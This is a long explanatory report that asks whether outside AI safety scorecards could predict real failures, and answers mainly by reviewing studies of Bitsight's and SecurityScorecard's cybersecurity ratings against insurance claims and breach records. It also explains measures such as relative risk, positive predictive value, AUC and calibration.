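# Whether third-party AI safety scores could predict real-world failures

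## What outside safety scores are and how to tell whether one predicts

A security rating is a score for an organisation's cybersecurity that an outside firm computes from what it can see on the internet. The firm works "outside-in", without the organisation's cooperation and without entering its internal network. Bitsight says it founded the security ratings business in 2011. SecurityScorecard, the other large rater, started in 2013. Beauchesne (2017), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, named two more, FICO and RiskRecon.

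Companies look up their own ratings and those of suppliers, partners and takeover targets. Insurers can use them in decisions about cyber insurance. IHS Markit's *Cybersecurity Factors* offered Bitsight's ratings to investors, and Moody's, in *Fortifying Risk Management with Advanced Cybersecurity Analytics*, describes building them into its credit and supply-chain products. The American Bankers Association's *Security Ratings* (2019) is more cautious, advising banks to treat a rating as a starting point and never as the only reason for choosing a supplier or setting the terms of an insurance policy.

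An AI safety scorecard is a set of grades that an outside body gives an AI company or model for its safety. Some scorecards grade companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers read evidence about nine developers and gave them letter grades in six areas. Others grade models by testing them. The Risk Index in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* averages six tests of hazardous behaviour into a number from 0 to 100, where lower is safer, and ranks models by that number on a public leaderboard. AILuminate, a test covered in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives models verbal ratings such as "Good" and "Very Good". If buyers, insurers and lawmakers come to rely on these scores, it will matter whether a bad score means failures are more likely. Researchers have studied the same question about security ratings for years.

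### How a security rating is made

SecurityScorecard's *Reduce cyber risk with the predictive power of security ratings* divides the rating process into three steps: mapping what a company owns on the internet, observing it, and assigning a score.

Mapping means finding the company's domain names and its IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. Raters search public registries and the domain name system, the directory that links names to numbers, and fill the gaps with their own methods. *A Deep Dive in Scoring Methodology* (Sohval, 2025) says that attribution can never be fully accurate, because cloud providers reassign addresses daily or even hourly. Sohval, who runs data science at SecurityScorecard, says that the firm typically attributes fewer than 5% of domains to the wrong organisation. The American Bankers Association points out that raters treat all addresses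 alike, so even when the map is correct, a bank may lose points for idle machines that it has cut off from anything important.

In a white paper on its method, Bitsight (2026) describes sensors across the internet that pick up traffic from infected machines. One technique is the sinkhole, a server that identifies infected machines by taking over an address that malicious software reports to. Without trying to break in, Bitsight also sends harmless queries to see which ports (the channels on which a machine accepts connections) are open, which software versions a server runs, and whether a company has set up the records that stop strangers from forging its email.

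Bitsight then sorts its findings into 26 "risk vectors", such as botnet infections or open ports, and ranks each organisation on each vector against all the others it rates. It multiplies the results by weights it has chosen and adds them up. Signs of infection carry 27% of the weight, upkeep of systems (which Bitsight calls diligence) 70.5%, and file sharing by staff 2.5%. It converts the sum to a rating on a scale from 250 to 900, where higher is better, though it currently uses only 300 to 820. A serious breach, in which an intruder gets at data or systems, lowers the rating for a while. Bitsight has changed the weights over time, so a company's rating can change even if the company does nothing. An older version reproduced by IHS Markit gave infections 55% and diligence 35%.

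SecurityScorecard gives each organisation a score from 0 to 100 and a letter grade, from A for 90 and above to F for below 60. For each type of fault, it compares the organisation's count with the average for organisations of similar size online, giving a value of 0 for no faults and 1 for an average number. It weights each type by how strongly it has correlated with breaches. When a breach becomes public, it takes 10% off the score, and this penalty fades over 30 days.

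Both firms correct for size, because a large organisation has more machines and so more faults for a scan to find. Bitsight gives the example of two companies with two infections each, one with two employees and one with 100,000, where the same count suggests very different standards of care. Correcting for size makes the rating a fairer measure of how well a company looks after its systems, but it also removes information a forecaster would want, because even a careful large company offers attackers more ways in.

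Neither firm can see much of what happens inside a company's network. Sohval acknowledges that if a company has an old server visible from the internet but strong internal defences around it, SecurityScorecard will probably score the company too low unless the company disputes the finding and sends evidence.

### Three claims a score can make

A score may describe practices, correlate with past failures, or predict later ones. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence.

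To support a description, a rater has to show that its observations are correct and cover the practices that matter. The Future of Life Institute makes a descriptive claim when it says that its index grades "safety practices". Those grades could be fair without helping a buyer predict which company will have the next serious incident. To show a correlation, someone has to compare scores with a record of failures and find that the parties that failed tend to have worse scores. To show that a score can forecast failures, someone must also set the score before the failures happen and test it on failures that were not used to build it.

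SecurityScorecard's best-known figure is a correlation that most buyers will read as a forecast. According to a SecurityScorecard help page, an organisation with an F is "statistically 13.8 times more likely to sustain a breach" than one with an A. The number comes from a backtest, a comparison with breaches that had already happened. Sohval (2024), in *Applying Machine Learning to Optimize the Correlation of SecurityScorecard Scores*, compared 16,583 publicly disclosed breaches from 2019 to mid-2023 with 16,583 unbreached organisations with a similar spread of sizes. He estimated when each breach began and averaged the victim's measurements from four weeks before that date to four weeks after it. He also tuned the weights to make the total score track breaches as closely as possible.

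This is decent evidence that the score correlates with breaches, but rather weak evidence that it predicts them. Half of each window falls after the estimated break-in, when the intruder's activity may be lowering the score. The unbreached group came from vendors that SecurityScorecard's customers follow, and companies watched this way may fix their visible faults more diligently than most. Sohval also doesn't describe testing the finished weights on breaches held back from the tuning. Such a test matters because a model generally looks better on the data used to build it than it deserves to, as Cook (2018) explains for medicine in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*.

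Sohval (2022), an earlier round of the same work under the same title, gives some idea of how much tuning the weights can raise the result. It covered 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019. With weights that experts chose before 2017, organisations graded F were 5.6 times as likely to have had a breach as those graded A. After Sohval tuned the weights on those breaches, the ratio rose to 7.7. The lower ratio is more believable because the experts could not have fitted their weights to breaches that had not happened yet.

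Bitsight lowers an organisation's rating after a serious incident, so current ratings will automatically correlate with past breaches to some extent. The penalty may still improve forecasts, since Bitsight finds that one incident is associated with further ones later. But anyone testing whether the ratings predict breaches has to use ratings from before the breach.

### How to measure prediction

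In an invented example, a rater scores 1,000 companies on 1 January and flags the 200 with the worst ratings. By the end of the year, 20 of the 1,000 have had a breach.

| | Breach during the year | No breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 188 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all scored parties that have an incident in a given period, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. In real data, it depends on who reports incidents. Sohval estimates that 60% to 89% of breaches never become public, and the American Bankers Association says that strict reporting rules alone make sectors such as banking look worse than others.

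Relative risk is the incident rate in one group divided by the rate in a comparison group. Among the flagged companies, 6% had a breach, compared with 1% of the rest, so the relative risk is 6. Raters like to advertise this measure. Bitsight reports that organisations with low ratings are more than five times as likely to have a breach as those with high ratings. The ratio depends heavily on which groups the rater compares. Comparing the worst grade with the best will usually give a far bigger ratio than comparing the worst grade with everyone else.

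The score flagged 12 of the 20 parties that later had an incident, so its true positive rate is 60%. It also flagged 188 of the 980 parties that had no incident, so its false positive rate is about 19%.

A buyer looking at one flagged supplier instead needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged parties that go on to have an incident.

> positive predictive value = (true positive rate × base rate) ÷ share of all parties flagged

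In the example this is (0.60 × 0.02) ÷ 0.20 = 0.06. A flagged company is six times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one, but 94% of flagged companies have no breach that year. A buyer who dropped all 200 would lose 188 suppliers that would not have had a breach and keep 8 that would. A 6% chance may be enough to justify a phone call and a closer look, but it is a weak reason to end a contract.

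Positive predictive value also changes with the base rate, even if the score sorts companies as well as before. With the true and false positive rates from the example, it falls to about 0.6% if only 0.2% of companies have a breach and rises to about 44% if 20% do. For the same reason, nobody can convert SecurityScorecard's ratio of 13.8 into a real company's probability of a breach. Sohval built the sample so that half the organisations had suffered a breach, and the ratio would be different in a population where breaches are rare.

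All these figures depend on where the rater sets the cutoff for a flag. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the chance that a randomly chosen party with an incident had a riskier score than a randomly chosen party without one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. The invented rating has only two levels, so many pairs tie. If each tie counts as half, its AUC is about 70%.

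Some studies report a rank-biserial correlation instead, as the insurance broker Marsh McLennan did when it compared SecurityScorecard's ratings with its own records of incidents. This measure uses the same pairs. It subtracts the share that the score orders wrongly from the share that it orders correctly, which gives 0 for guessing and 1 or −1 for a perfect ordering. If r is the correlation, then

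> AUC = (1 + |r|) ÷ 2

The bars around r remove the minus sign, which appears when a high score stands for low risk. The formula assumes that the correlation runs in the expected direction. If companies with better scores had more incidents, the AUC would be below 50%. In the example, r is about 0.41 in size, which gives the same 70%. The conversion is useful because a small correlation can seem to predict more than it does. In a large enough sample, an r of −0.1 will be statistically significant, but it corresponds to an AUC of 55%, close to the 50% of a coin toss.

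AUC depends only on the order of the scores, as Cook notes, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match the rates later observed. An insurer needs calibrated predictions to set prices, because a model can rank every client correctly and still put all their risks at double the true level.

Added predictive value is how much a score improves a forecast that already uses simple facts the buyer knows, such as size and sector. Medical researchers learned to ask for it after many disappointments. Cook writes that many promising blood markers for heart disease were strongly associated with illness but barely changed the AUC. The 2026 review *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention* explains that the usual reason is that a marker can be associated with later heart trouble but add nothing to a model that includes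 age, diabetes and kidney function, because those facts already carry the same information.

To test a security rating in this way, a researcher builds one forecast from size and sector and another that adds the rating, then compares them on companies that weren't used to build either. The rating has to improve on size, which is already a strong predictor. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies with revenue above $1 billion had incidents at about six times the rate of those below $100 million. If the 200 flagged companies in the example were simply the 200 largest, the relative risk would still be 6 and the AUC still 70%, but the buyer could have made the same forecast from a list of annual revenues.

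## Security ratings compared with insurance claims and reported breaches

A test of security ratings needs a reliable record of which organisations had incidents. Raters can gather breaches from news reports and official registers, but miss those that never become public. An insurance broker has a better record, because clients have to report a loss if they want an insurer to cover it. Both Bitsight and SecurityScorecard have therefore had their ratings compared with the files of Marsh McLennan, the world's largest insurance broker.

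### Bitsight's ratings and Marsh McLennan's claims

For its paper *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents*, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched ratings that Bitsight supplied for 365,000 organisations with its own records of clients that had bought cyber insurance through it. About 12,000 organisations appeared in both sets, some of them in several years, which gave almost 16,000 company-years. The paper counted an incident when a malicious attack, such as ransomware or a data breach, led a client to notify its insurer or make a claim between 2018 and 2021. The incident rate was 2.35% a year, or roughly 375 incidents in total.

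Bitsight (2022) wrote in its press release that Marsh McLennan had analysed data on 365,000 organisations, and did not mention the 12,000. Bitsight's *Marsh McLennan Study* (2022), a help page for customers, states that the broker compared the records of 365,000 organisations, which overstates the sample about thirtyfold.

The test still has the best design of any published by a rater. Marsh McLennan took each company's rating at the beginning of a year and counted incidents during that year, so a breach could not lower the rating that was supposed to predict it. It also did not share its claims data with Bitsight, so Bitsight could not fit its formula to them.

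Compared with companies rated 750 or more, the incident rate was 1.1 times as high for companies rated 700 to 750, 1.5 times for 650 to 700, 3.2 times for 500 to 650, and 4.8 times for 300 to 500. Most of the increase comes below 650, and the rate differs little between the two groups rated 700 or higher.

Marsh McLennan ranked Bitsight's measures by their rank-biserial correlation with incidents, and the overall rating came fifth, behind four of its own components: how quickly a company patches known vulnerabilities, how current its desktop software is, whether its machines run potentially unwanted programs, and how current its mobile software is. Marsh McLennan attributed this to Bitsight giving those components less weight than others that tracked incidents less closely.

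Bitsight planned to revise the rating partly on the basis of this study. That seems sensible, but researchers cannot then use the same incidents to test how well the new rating predicts. Bitsight's *Why is the Ratings Algorithm Updated* describes such revisions as periodic, so the ratio of 4.8 applies to an older formula than the one behind today's ratings.

The results for single components look smoother than the underlying data. Risk sometimes fell as a grade got worse, which Marsh McLennan attributed to chance. It often averaged neighbouring grades, so in its summary table the risk never falls as grades worsen. Chance is a plausible explanation with so few incidents, but it also makes the exact ratios unreliable. The 4.8 is probably among the least reliable, because few companies have ratings below 500.

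Bitsight calls the study independent, and Marsh McLennan chose the method and held the incident records. But Bitsight published the paper, which names no funder, and Marsh McLennan has commercial ties to the ratings business. In January of the same year, SecurityScorecard (2022) announced that Marsh McLennan would use its data in client work and that the two firms would do joint research to educate the market about risk.

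### What a ratio of 4.8 means for one company

Marsh McLennan reported how much riskier each band was than the best one, but gave an incident rate only for the whole sample, which was 2.35%. Every other band had a higher rate than the best band, so the best band's rate cannot exceed that average. The worst band's rate was 4.8 times the best band's.

> incident rate in the worst band ≤ 4.8 × 2.35% ≈ 11.3%

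At least 88% of company-years in the worst band therefore had no recorded incident.

The best band's real rate was probably lower than 2.35%, since it could only come close to that figure if almost every company belonged to the band. A better estimate requires the share of companies in each band. In another sample, described in an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 41% of companies had Bitsight ratings of 740 or more, 47% had 640 to 730, and 12% had 630 or less. If Marsh McLennan's clients had a similar spread, the average client would have had about 1.4 times the risk of a client in the best band. Dividing 2.35% by 1.4 gives about 1.7% for the best band, and the other bands' rates can be calculated from the published ratios.

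| Bitsight rating | Risk relative to best band | Highest possible yearly rate | Rough estimate of yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 700–750 | 1.1 | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| 650–700 | 1.5 | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| 500–650 | 3.2 | 7.5% | 5% |
| 300–500 | 4.8 | 11.3% | 8% |

The spread in the last column comes from different companies in a later year, so the column is only a guide. On the same assumptions, a buyer who flagged every supplier rated below about 650 would flag 12% of them and catch a little over a quarter of the incidents. About 5% or 6% of the flagged suppliers would have an incident within the year. The AUC would be about 60%, so the ratings would rank suppliers better than guessing but far from reliably.

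This is useful to someone assessing thousands of companies, because a difference between 2% and 8% adds up over many policies or contracts. It is much less informative about any one supplier.

Verisk, which models risks for insurers, found even lower rates using Bitsight's data. According to Bitsight's summary, the probability of a breach was below 1% for companies rated 700 or higher and nearly 3% for those rated below 500, so about 97 in 100 of the poorly rated companies had no breach.

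Marsh McLennan (2023) later studied organisations' internal security controls. Organisations that used automated hardening, which applies secure settings to servers and operating systems, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those without it. This one control was associated with a larger difference in risk than there was between the lowest and highest Bitsight ratings. Hardening may not explain all of the difference, since companies that use it probably do other things well too.

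### Bitsight's tests against public breaches

In about November 2015, Bitsight described a test of its own ratings in *From the Server Room to the Board Room*. The company compared 2,671 publicly disclosed breaches, from a registry maintained by the insurance consultancy Advisen, with the ratings of 27,458 companies over two years. Companies rated 400 or lower were five times as likely to have had a breach as those rated 700 or higher.

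The ratio is close to Marsh McLennan's, which counts in its favour. But in its summary for customers, Bitsight doesn't state whether it took each rating before or after the breach, which is crucial. The number of breaches is also surprisingly high. It is almost 10 per 100 companies over two years, or about twice the yearly rate in Marsh McLennan's claims, even though public lists miss many breaches. The two studies probably counted different kinds of events, or Bitsight's sample included unusually many breached companies.

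Later work found larger ratios. Bitsight analysed hundreds of ransomware attacks over five six-month periods and found that companies with ratings below 600 were 6.4 times as likely to be victims as those with ratings of 750 or more. On a product page, Bitsight now gives a ratio of 7.9 for ratings between 300 and 500. Bitsight had changed both the outcome and the groups it compared, so the larger ratios don't show that the rating improved. Marsh McLennan noticed that the choice of outcome affects the result, since slow patching was associated with a smaller increase in risk in its claims than Bitsight had reported for ransomware alone.

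Bitsight said in *Should Security Ratings Require Independent Verification?* that no other rater had independent evidence that its ratings correlated with breaches. For its own ratings, it cited AIR, then the name of Verisk's modelling business, and IHS Markit. IHS Markit, a Bitsight partner, sold investors indicators derived from Bitsight's ratings, so it was not disinterested.

IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019) measured how far each listed company's rating was above or below its industry median, then counted breaches in the following month. This method has the advantage of removing much of the difference between industries, such as banks, which tend to have high ratings, and media companies, which tend to have low ones. In North America, which had by far the most recorded breaches, companies with weaker ratings fairly consistently had more breaches.

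Elsewhere there was too little data to show much. In developed Europe, the monthly breach rate was 0.27% for companies more than 200 points below their industry's median and 0.26%, based on a single breach, for those more than 200 points above it. IHS Markit suggested that companies outside North America may disclose fewer of their breaches.

At least one study that Bitsight has offered as proof measured botnet infections rather than breaches. Campanelli's *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach* presented the study to Bitsight's readers as evidence about breaches. The researchers, one of whom had worked at Bitsight, had correlated other outside measurements with botnet infections. Bitsight's rating already includes botnet infections, and most of them never lead to a reported breach.

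### SecurityScorecard's evidence and the figure of 13.8

SecurityScorecard also compared its ratings with Marsh McLennan's records, covering incidents from 2019 to 2021 at about 12,000 organisations. Staff from both firms worked on the comparison, but the client data stayed on Marsh McLennan's network. They defined an incident more broadly than the Bitsight study did, to include accidents and any "notice of circumstance", in which a client warns its insurer about an event that may lead to a claim. SecurityScorecard gives an overall incident rate of 3.1%, but its breakdown by revenue implies about 3.9%. It does not explain the difference.

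Seven of SecurityScorecard's factor scores had a statistically significant correlation with incidents. Endpoint security, which covers outdated browsers and operating systems, ranked first, followed by patching speed. The overall score was not among the seven. It appeared only in the results for 172 arts and entertainment companies, where it ranked first, and that group had six or seven incidents. Bitsight's rating ranked fifth. These results suggest that a buyer may learn more from a few well-chosen component scores than from an overall score.

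The analysts also split the companies by revenue, which partly guards against mistaking the effect of size for the effect of poor security. Endpoint security was still the leading factor among companies with revenue of $100 million to $500 million and among those above $1 billion. For the 559 companies in between, the analysts found only statistical noise.

SecurityScorecard's product page *Security Ratings That Reflect Real-Time Risk* states that companies with "a poor rating" are 13.8 times more likely to suffer a breach. This is the company's best-known figure, and it is not based on the insurance claims. It compares companies rated F with those rated A, the two ends of the scale. In Sohval's full set of ratios, a B carries 2.9 times the risk of an A, a C 5.4 times and a D 9.2 times. For a buyer choosing between a supplier rated F and one rated C, the ratio would therefore be about 2.6.

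Neither the paper behind the 13.8 nor Sohval's earlier one describes a test on later breaches. To check the earlier paper's ratio of 7.7, Sohval drew 100 random samples, each with 30,000 unbreached organisations and all 2,228 breaches that he had used to tune the weights. He estimated that the ratio varies by 0.9 either way when the unbreached organisations change. This check cannot show how well the weights would work on new breaches, because every sample contained the same 2,228.

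In the later paper, Sohval divided the period from 2019 to mid-2023 into quarters. He could have run a better test by fitting the weights to the early quarters and trying them on the later ones, but he reported one set of ratios for the whole period.

He also reported a 79% improvement over the previous scoring method. The 13.8 is 79% higher than the earlier paper's 7.7, but the 7.7 came from different breaches and a different comparison group. If he calculated the improvement from these two figures, the new samples may account for some of it.

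Sohval's study is stronger in two other respects. He placed the start of each breach 90 days before the midpoint of the dates the victim reported. If an attack was short and the victim dated it correctly, his eight-week window of measurements closed about two months before the attack. The intruder could have affected the measurements only in breaches that went unnoticed for longer. Sohval also matched the two groups by size, so size probably doesn't explain most of his ratio of 13.8. It could explain a good part of the ratio in the study of Bitsight's ratings, for which Marsh McLennan reported no such matching.

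The choice of breach record affects which faults seem to matter. Weak encryption settings on web connections correlated most strongly with breaches in Sohval's data, but Bitsight's two measures of those settings ranked ninth and eleventh out of 13 in Marsh McLennan's claims. Outdated browsers and operating systems ranked high in both. Differences in how the raters measure faults may explain some of this, but a score tuned to public breaches might also give too much weight to faults that have little to do with insured losses.

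### The hospital study

American hospitals have to report any breach that affects more than 500 patients, and the government publishes the reports. Choi and Johnson (2021) used these reports to test Bitsight's ratings in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*. They identified 257 hospitals with a breach between 2014 and 2019 and matched them with 331 others that were similar in ownership, teaching status, number of beds, revenue and expenses. The sample covered six years for each hospital, or 3,528 hospital-years in total.

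Matching was necessary because hospitals that have breaches tend to be larger and are more often teaching hospitals. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, which used a different sample, hospitals with a breach averaged 349 beds and the others averaged 225. About 61% of the hospitals with a breach were teaching hospitals, compared with 7% of the others.

After matching, Choi and Johnson ran a regression that compared each hospital with itself in other years and allowed for changes that affected all hospitals in a given year. The result therefore could not come from anything about a hospital that stayed the same over the period, which would usually include its approximate size. They used the previous month's rating, except in the year after a breach, when they used the rating from the month before the breach.

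Each additional point on Bitsight's scale was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach (the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach). This association was statistically significant (p = 0.015) and compounds to about 45% lower odds over 100 points. Bitsight's narrower score for signs of infection had a weaker association, with 0.4% lower odds per point (p = 0.043).

This is good evidence that a fall in a hospital's rating is a warning sign, but weaker evidence about whether the rating can rank different hospitals. The regression compares each hospital only with itself, so the 331 hospitals without a breach had no influence on the estimate because their outcome never changed. Choi and Johnson also acknowledge that they could not control for changes within a hospital, such as a major new computer system, that might affect both the rating and the risk of a breach.

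The paper's absolute probabilities are much less convincing. In the results, a hospital's estimated chance of a breach within a year is 49% at a rating of 300 and 38% at a rating of 400. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 74%. The abstract gives a range of 14% to 33% for poorly rated hospitals, and the paper doesn't reconcile this range with the figures in the results.

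All of these numbers are far above the usual rate. Choi and Johnson started from about 4,800 hospitals, so 257 breaches over six years is roughly 1% per hospital-year. *Beyond the click*, which used a different breach database, reported a share of 3%. Hospitals with breaches made up a much larger share of the matched sample than of hospitals nationally, and this kind of regression cannot recover a hospital's actual risk without further assumptions. The 0.6% is still useful, but the 49% is not a usable estimate of risk for an insurer or a patient.

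The paper discloses that Johnson had advised Bitsight in its early days and still held stock options from 2012–2013. Bitsight provided the ratings but no money, and Choi had no connection with the firm.

### Other explanations for the correlation

Across these studies, organisations with poor ratings had more incidents, and the pattern is consistent enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less clear how much of the difference reflects security.

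Unreported breaches can bias the ratios in either direction. Every "unbreached" group includes some organisations that had a breach but never noticed or disclosed it. If non-reporting is unrelated to ratings, this makes the groups look more alike than they are, and the true ratio is higher than the published one. But disclosure may well vary with ratings. Large listed companies attract more scrutiny than small private ones, and if they also tend to have lower ratings, the public record will exaggerate the link between low ratings and breaches. Claims data reduce but don't eliminate the problem, because clients have little reason to report losses too small for their policies to cover.

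Insured companies are also a selected group, because insurers question applicants before selling a policy and some already look at security ratings. A company with a poor rating that still obtained cover may have convinced the insurer that its internal defences were good. Companies with equally poor ratings and weak defences may have been unable to buy a policy, and would then be missing from Marsh McLennan's files. This would make the ratings look less predictive among its clients than they are among companies in general. The ratios might therefore be higher for a buyer checking uninsured suppliers, but this can't be determined from the claims.

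Commercial interest probably inflates the published results. Apart from the hospital study, each of these comparisons reached the public through a firm that sells ratings or products built on them. The firm can choose which outcome to study, which grades to compare and whether to publish. The results could still be accurate, and Marsh McLennan's control over its own claims data is a real safeguard. The ratio of 4.8 from that data is much lower than the 13.8 that SecurityScorecard produced alone, although the two concern different ratings and different kinds of incident.

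Company size is the most serious problem for the study of Bitsight's ratings. IHS Markit found that larger companies consistently had lower Bitsight ratings. In developed Europe, the average was 605 for companies worth more than $5 billion and 667 for those worth less than $1 billion. Larger companies also have many more incidents. In the data for SecurityScorecard's study, the incident rate was 1.6% for companies with revenue below $100 million and about 7.9% for all larger companies combined.

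Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that companies above $100 million make up 10% of the best rating band and 60% of the worst, and that the rating carries no information beyond size. The best band would have an incident rate of about 2.2% and the worst about 5.4%. Size alone could therefore produce a ratio of 2.4, half the published ratio of 4.8, even if all the companies maintained their systems equally well. The hospital study and Sohval's size matching suggest that ratings do carry some information beyond size, but none of these studies measured how much a rating improves a forecast that already uses size and sector.

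## Forecasting models built from outside data

Bitsight and SecurityScorecard choose how much each visible fault counts towards a rating. Academic researchers have taken similar outside data and used a computer program to set the weights. The program compares measurements of organisations that had an incident with measurements of others that apparently did not, and searches for the combination that best separates the two groups. The researchers then test that combination on organisations that were not in the original data. The results give some idea of how much outside data can reveal about future breaches, whatever formula a rater uses.

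### A forecast from 258 measurements

In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested how well outside data could forecast an organisation's security incidents without its cooperation. Most of them worked at the University of Michigan, and two were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics.

They collected 258 measurements of each network. Five covered misconfigurations, such as security certificates that browsers don't trust or mail servers that forward anyone's email. Another 180 were daily counts, over 60 days, of the network's addresses on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other machines. One was the network's size, measured in addresses.

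The remaining 72 summarised the blacklist counts. For each network, the researchers marked periods when the count was well above the network's average as bad and periods when it was well below as good. They measured how long the bad periods lasted and how often they came back. A network that gets off the blacklists quickly probably has staff who notice infections and clean them up.

The incidents came from more than 1,000 reports in three public collections, dated August 2013 to December 2014. Liu and colleagues left out equipment theft and deliberate misuse by insiders, but kept defaced websites and attacks that knocked sites offline. Most of their incidents involved websites, and many of these would probably never have led to an insurance claim.

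Their program was a random forest. It builds many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the measurements, and averages their results into a probability. The researchers trained it on roughly the earlier half of the incidents and tested it on the later half. The misconfiguration data were older than every incident, and the blacklist data for each victim came from the two months before the month of its incident. The test was therefore a real forecast, unlike the backtest behind SecurityScorecard's figure of 13.8.

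With one cutoff, the model flagged 90% of the later victims and 10% of the organisations without a known incident. A stricter cutoff lowered these figures to 88% and 4%.

The timing of the data could have made these results look too good. The victims' blacklist data came from just before their own incidents, but the data for all the non-victims came from before the first incident in the test period, so any general change in the blacklists over the year could have helped the model tell the groups apart. For one of the collections, Liu and colleagues also ran a test in which everyone's data came from the same two months and the incidents followed up to a year later. The model did about as well, so the difference in timing probably wasn't a serious problem.

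The choice of victims and non-victims is a bigger concern. Incident reports name organisations, but the measurements are of internet addresses, and the two don't always match. For example, hackers defaced the website of Mansfield, Ohio, which ran on machines owned by Linode, a cloud hosting company. The researchers couldn't separate the city's addresses from those of Linode's other customers, so they counted Linode's whole network as the victim. They kept such cases because leaving them out would have made the sample too small. Some of the "victims" were therefore hosting companies, whose large networks contain machines run by many customers.

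The non-victims were a random sample from about 2.9 million registered networks. Many were probably small and obscure, and unlikely to appear in a news report whatever happened to them. A model can look very accurate if its main task is to distinguish prominent organisations and large hosts from networks like these. It is harder to distinguish between two established suppliers, as a buyer may need to do.

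### Why misconfigurations predicted poorly on their own

Misconfigurations contributed most to the random forest's predictions, with 32% of the total. The daily blacklist counts contributed 30%, the 60-day summaries of those counts 26%, and network size 10%. Untrusted certificates alone accounted for 15%, perhaps because so many of the incidents involved badly managed websites.

Yet when the researchers built a separate model from each group, the one that used only misconfigurations did worst, behind even the model that used only network size, which is a single number.

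The two results are compatible because the importance figures measure what a group contributes alongside all the others. Suppose half of a network's certificates are faulty. If the network has only two certificates, this may be one forgotten test page, but if it has 2,000, it suggests serious neglect. The percentage is the same in both cases, so a model can distinguish them only if it also uses the network's size. This is one possible explanation, and Liu and colleagues conclude only that misconfigurations add information that the other measurements lack.

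The summaries of the blacklist counts produced the best model of any single type of data. Among these summaries, the length and frequency of bad periods mattered about twice as much as the number of blacklisted addresses. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's habits predict its future better than the threats it faces because habits change more slowly. Marsh McLennan's claims data fit this explanation, since patching speed, a habit, was one of the strongest predictors for both raters.

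*Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) also found that misconfigurations are a weak signal. It used Bitsight's measurements of almost 37,000 organisations in 2015, and Jacobs worked at Bitsight at the time. Its outcome measure was botnet infections per employee, so this is apparently the study that Bitsight presented as evidence about breaches.

File sharing through BitTorrent had a rank correlation of 0.73 with infections, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlations for faulty certificates, badly configured encryption and exposed services were all between 0.14 and 0.18 in size. In separate analyses of each industry, only file sharing had a consistent effect. It may also cause infections directly, because many shared files contain malicious software.

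They report that organisations with file sharing had 318 times as many infections per employee as those without, other things being equal. But in their equation, this ratio applies to an organisation that shares one file per employee, which is extremely high. Nine in ten of the organisations with any file sharing had fewer than 0.02 shared files per employee, and at that level the equation gives a ratio of about 12.

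Edwards and colleagues averaged both the faults and the infections over the same year, so their result is a correlation rather than a forecast. They looked only briefly at data breaches and reported, as a preliminary finding, that organisations with a breach were more likely to have file sharing or botnet activity. Size might explain this link, because large organisations would tend to have more breaches, file sharing and botnet activity.

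### Forecasts from business details, websites and tweets

Some of the same Michigan researchers also built a forecast that leaves out security measurements. If prominence and size explain much of the other models' success, this forecast should do nearly as well.

Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritizing Security Spending*, used an organisation's sector, number of employees, region and web traffic to estimate which type of incident it would have if it had one. They trained their model on incidents from 2013 and tested it on those from 2014. On average, an organisation could cover 90% of incidents by preparing for 70% of the types. This could help a company divide up its security budget, but a buyer couldn't use it to judge which company is more likely to have a breach.

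*Risky business* (Sarabi, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2016) then used business details to separate victims from non-victims. Its model flagged 90% of victims and 11% of non-victims, almost the same as the network model's 90% and 10%.

Network measurements may still be useful, because the two models had different tasks. Liu and colleagues were forecasting incidents on networks. The business model covered any breach or loss of data, and the public database behind it includes stolen laptops and records sent to the wrong person. A scan of a company's servers reveals little about the risk of a lost laptop, which depends partly on the number of employees. Still, a 90% detection rate is not enough to show that a model has measured the quality of anyone's security. *Is Bigger Safer?* supports this point. It compared American breaches from 2005 to 2017 with public information about the organisations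 and linked both size and name recognition to higher risk.

The most recent model in this group uses only data from websites. Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, argue that scanning internet addresses works badly for small companies, many of which rent space from cloud providers and have no addresses of their own. But almost every company has a website. The researchers' program visited each site and recorded the technologies it used, such as publishing software, advertising tools and visitor trackers, producing 1,013 measurements.

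The researchers trained one version of the model on 817 victims from a general breach database and another on 931 ransomware victims, all from 2022 and 2023. For comparison, they used 3,971 randomly chosen popular websites with a privacy policy, which they took as a sign that an organisation ran the site. The AUC was 92.3% for general breaches and 86.7% for ransomware. These results are impressive because anyone could collect the data cheaply.

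The model may be picking out organisations that are worth attacking, or whose breaches make the news, as well as those with poor security. Visitor trackers were the second most influential group of measurements, after the software that runs the site. The program found 55 technologies on the website of the genetic testing company 23andMe, including nine kinds of visitor tracker. A site like that probably belongs to a large business with plenty of customer data.

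These AUCs also come from splitting the organisations at random, so the model could learn from 2023 incidents and then "predict" incidents from 2022. In a harder test, Sarabi and colleagues trained the model on one kind of victim and tried it on the other. The AUC fell by 7.4 points in both directions, to 84.9% on general breaches and 79.3% on ransomware. A score fitted to one record of incidents can therefore lose considerable accuracy on another, even with the same comparison group.

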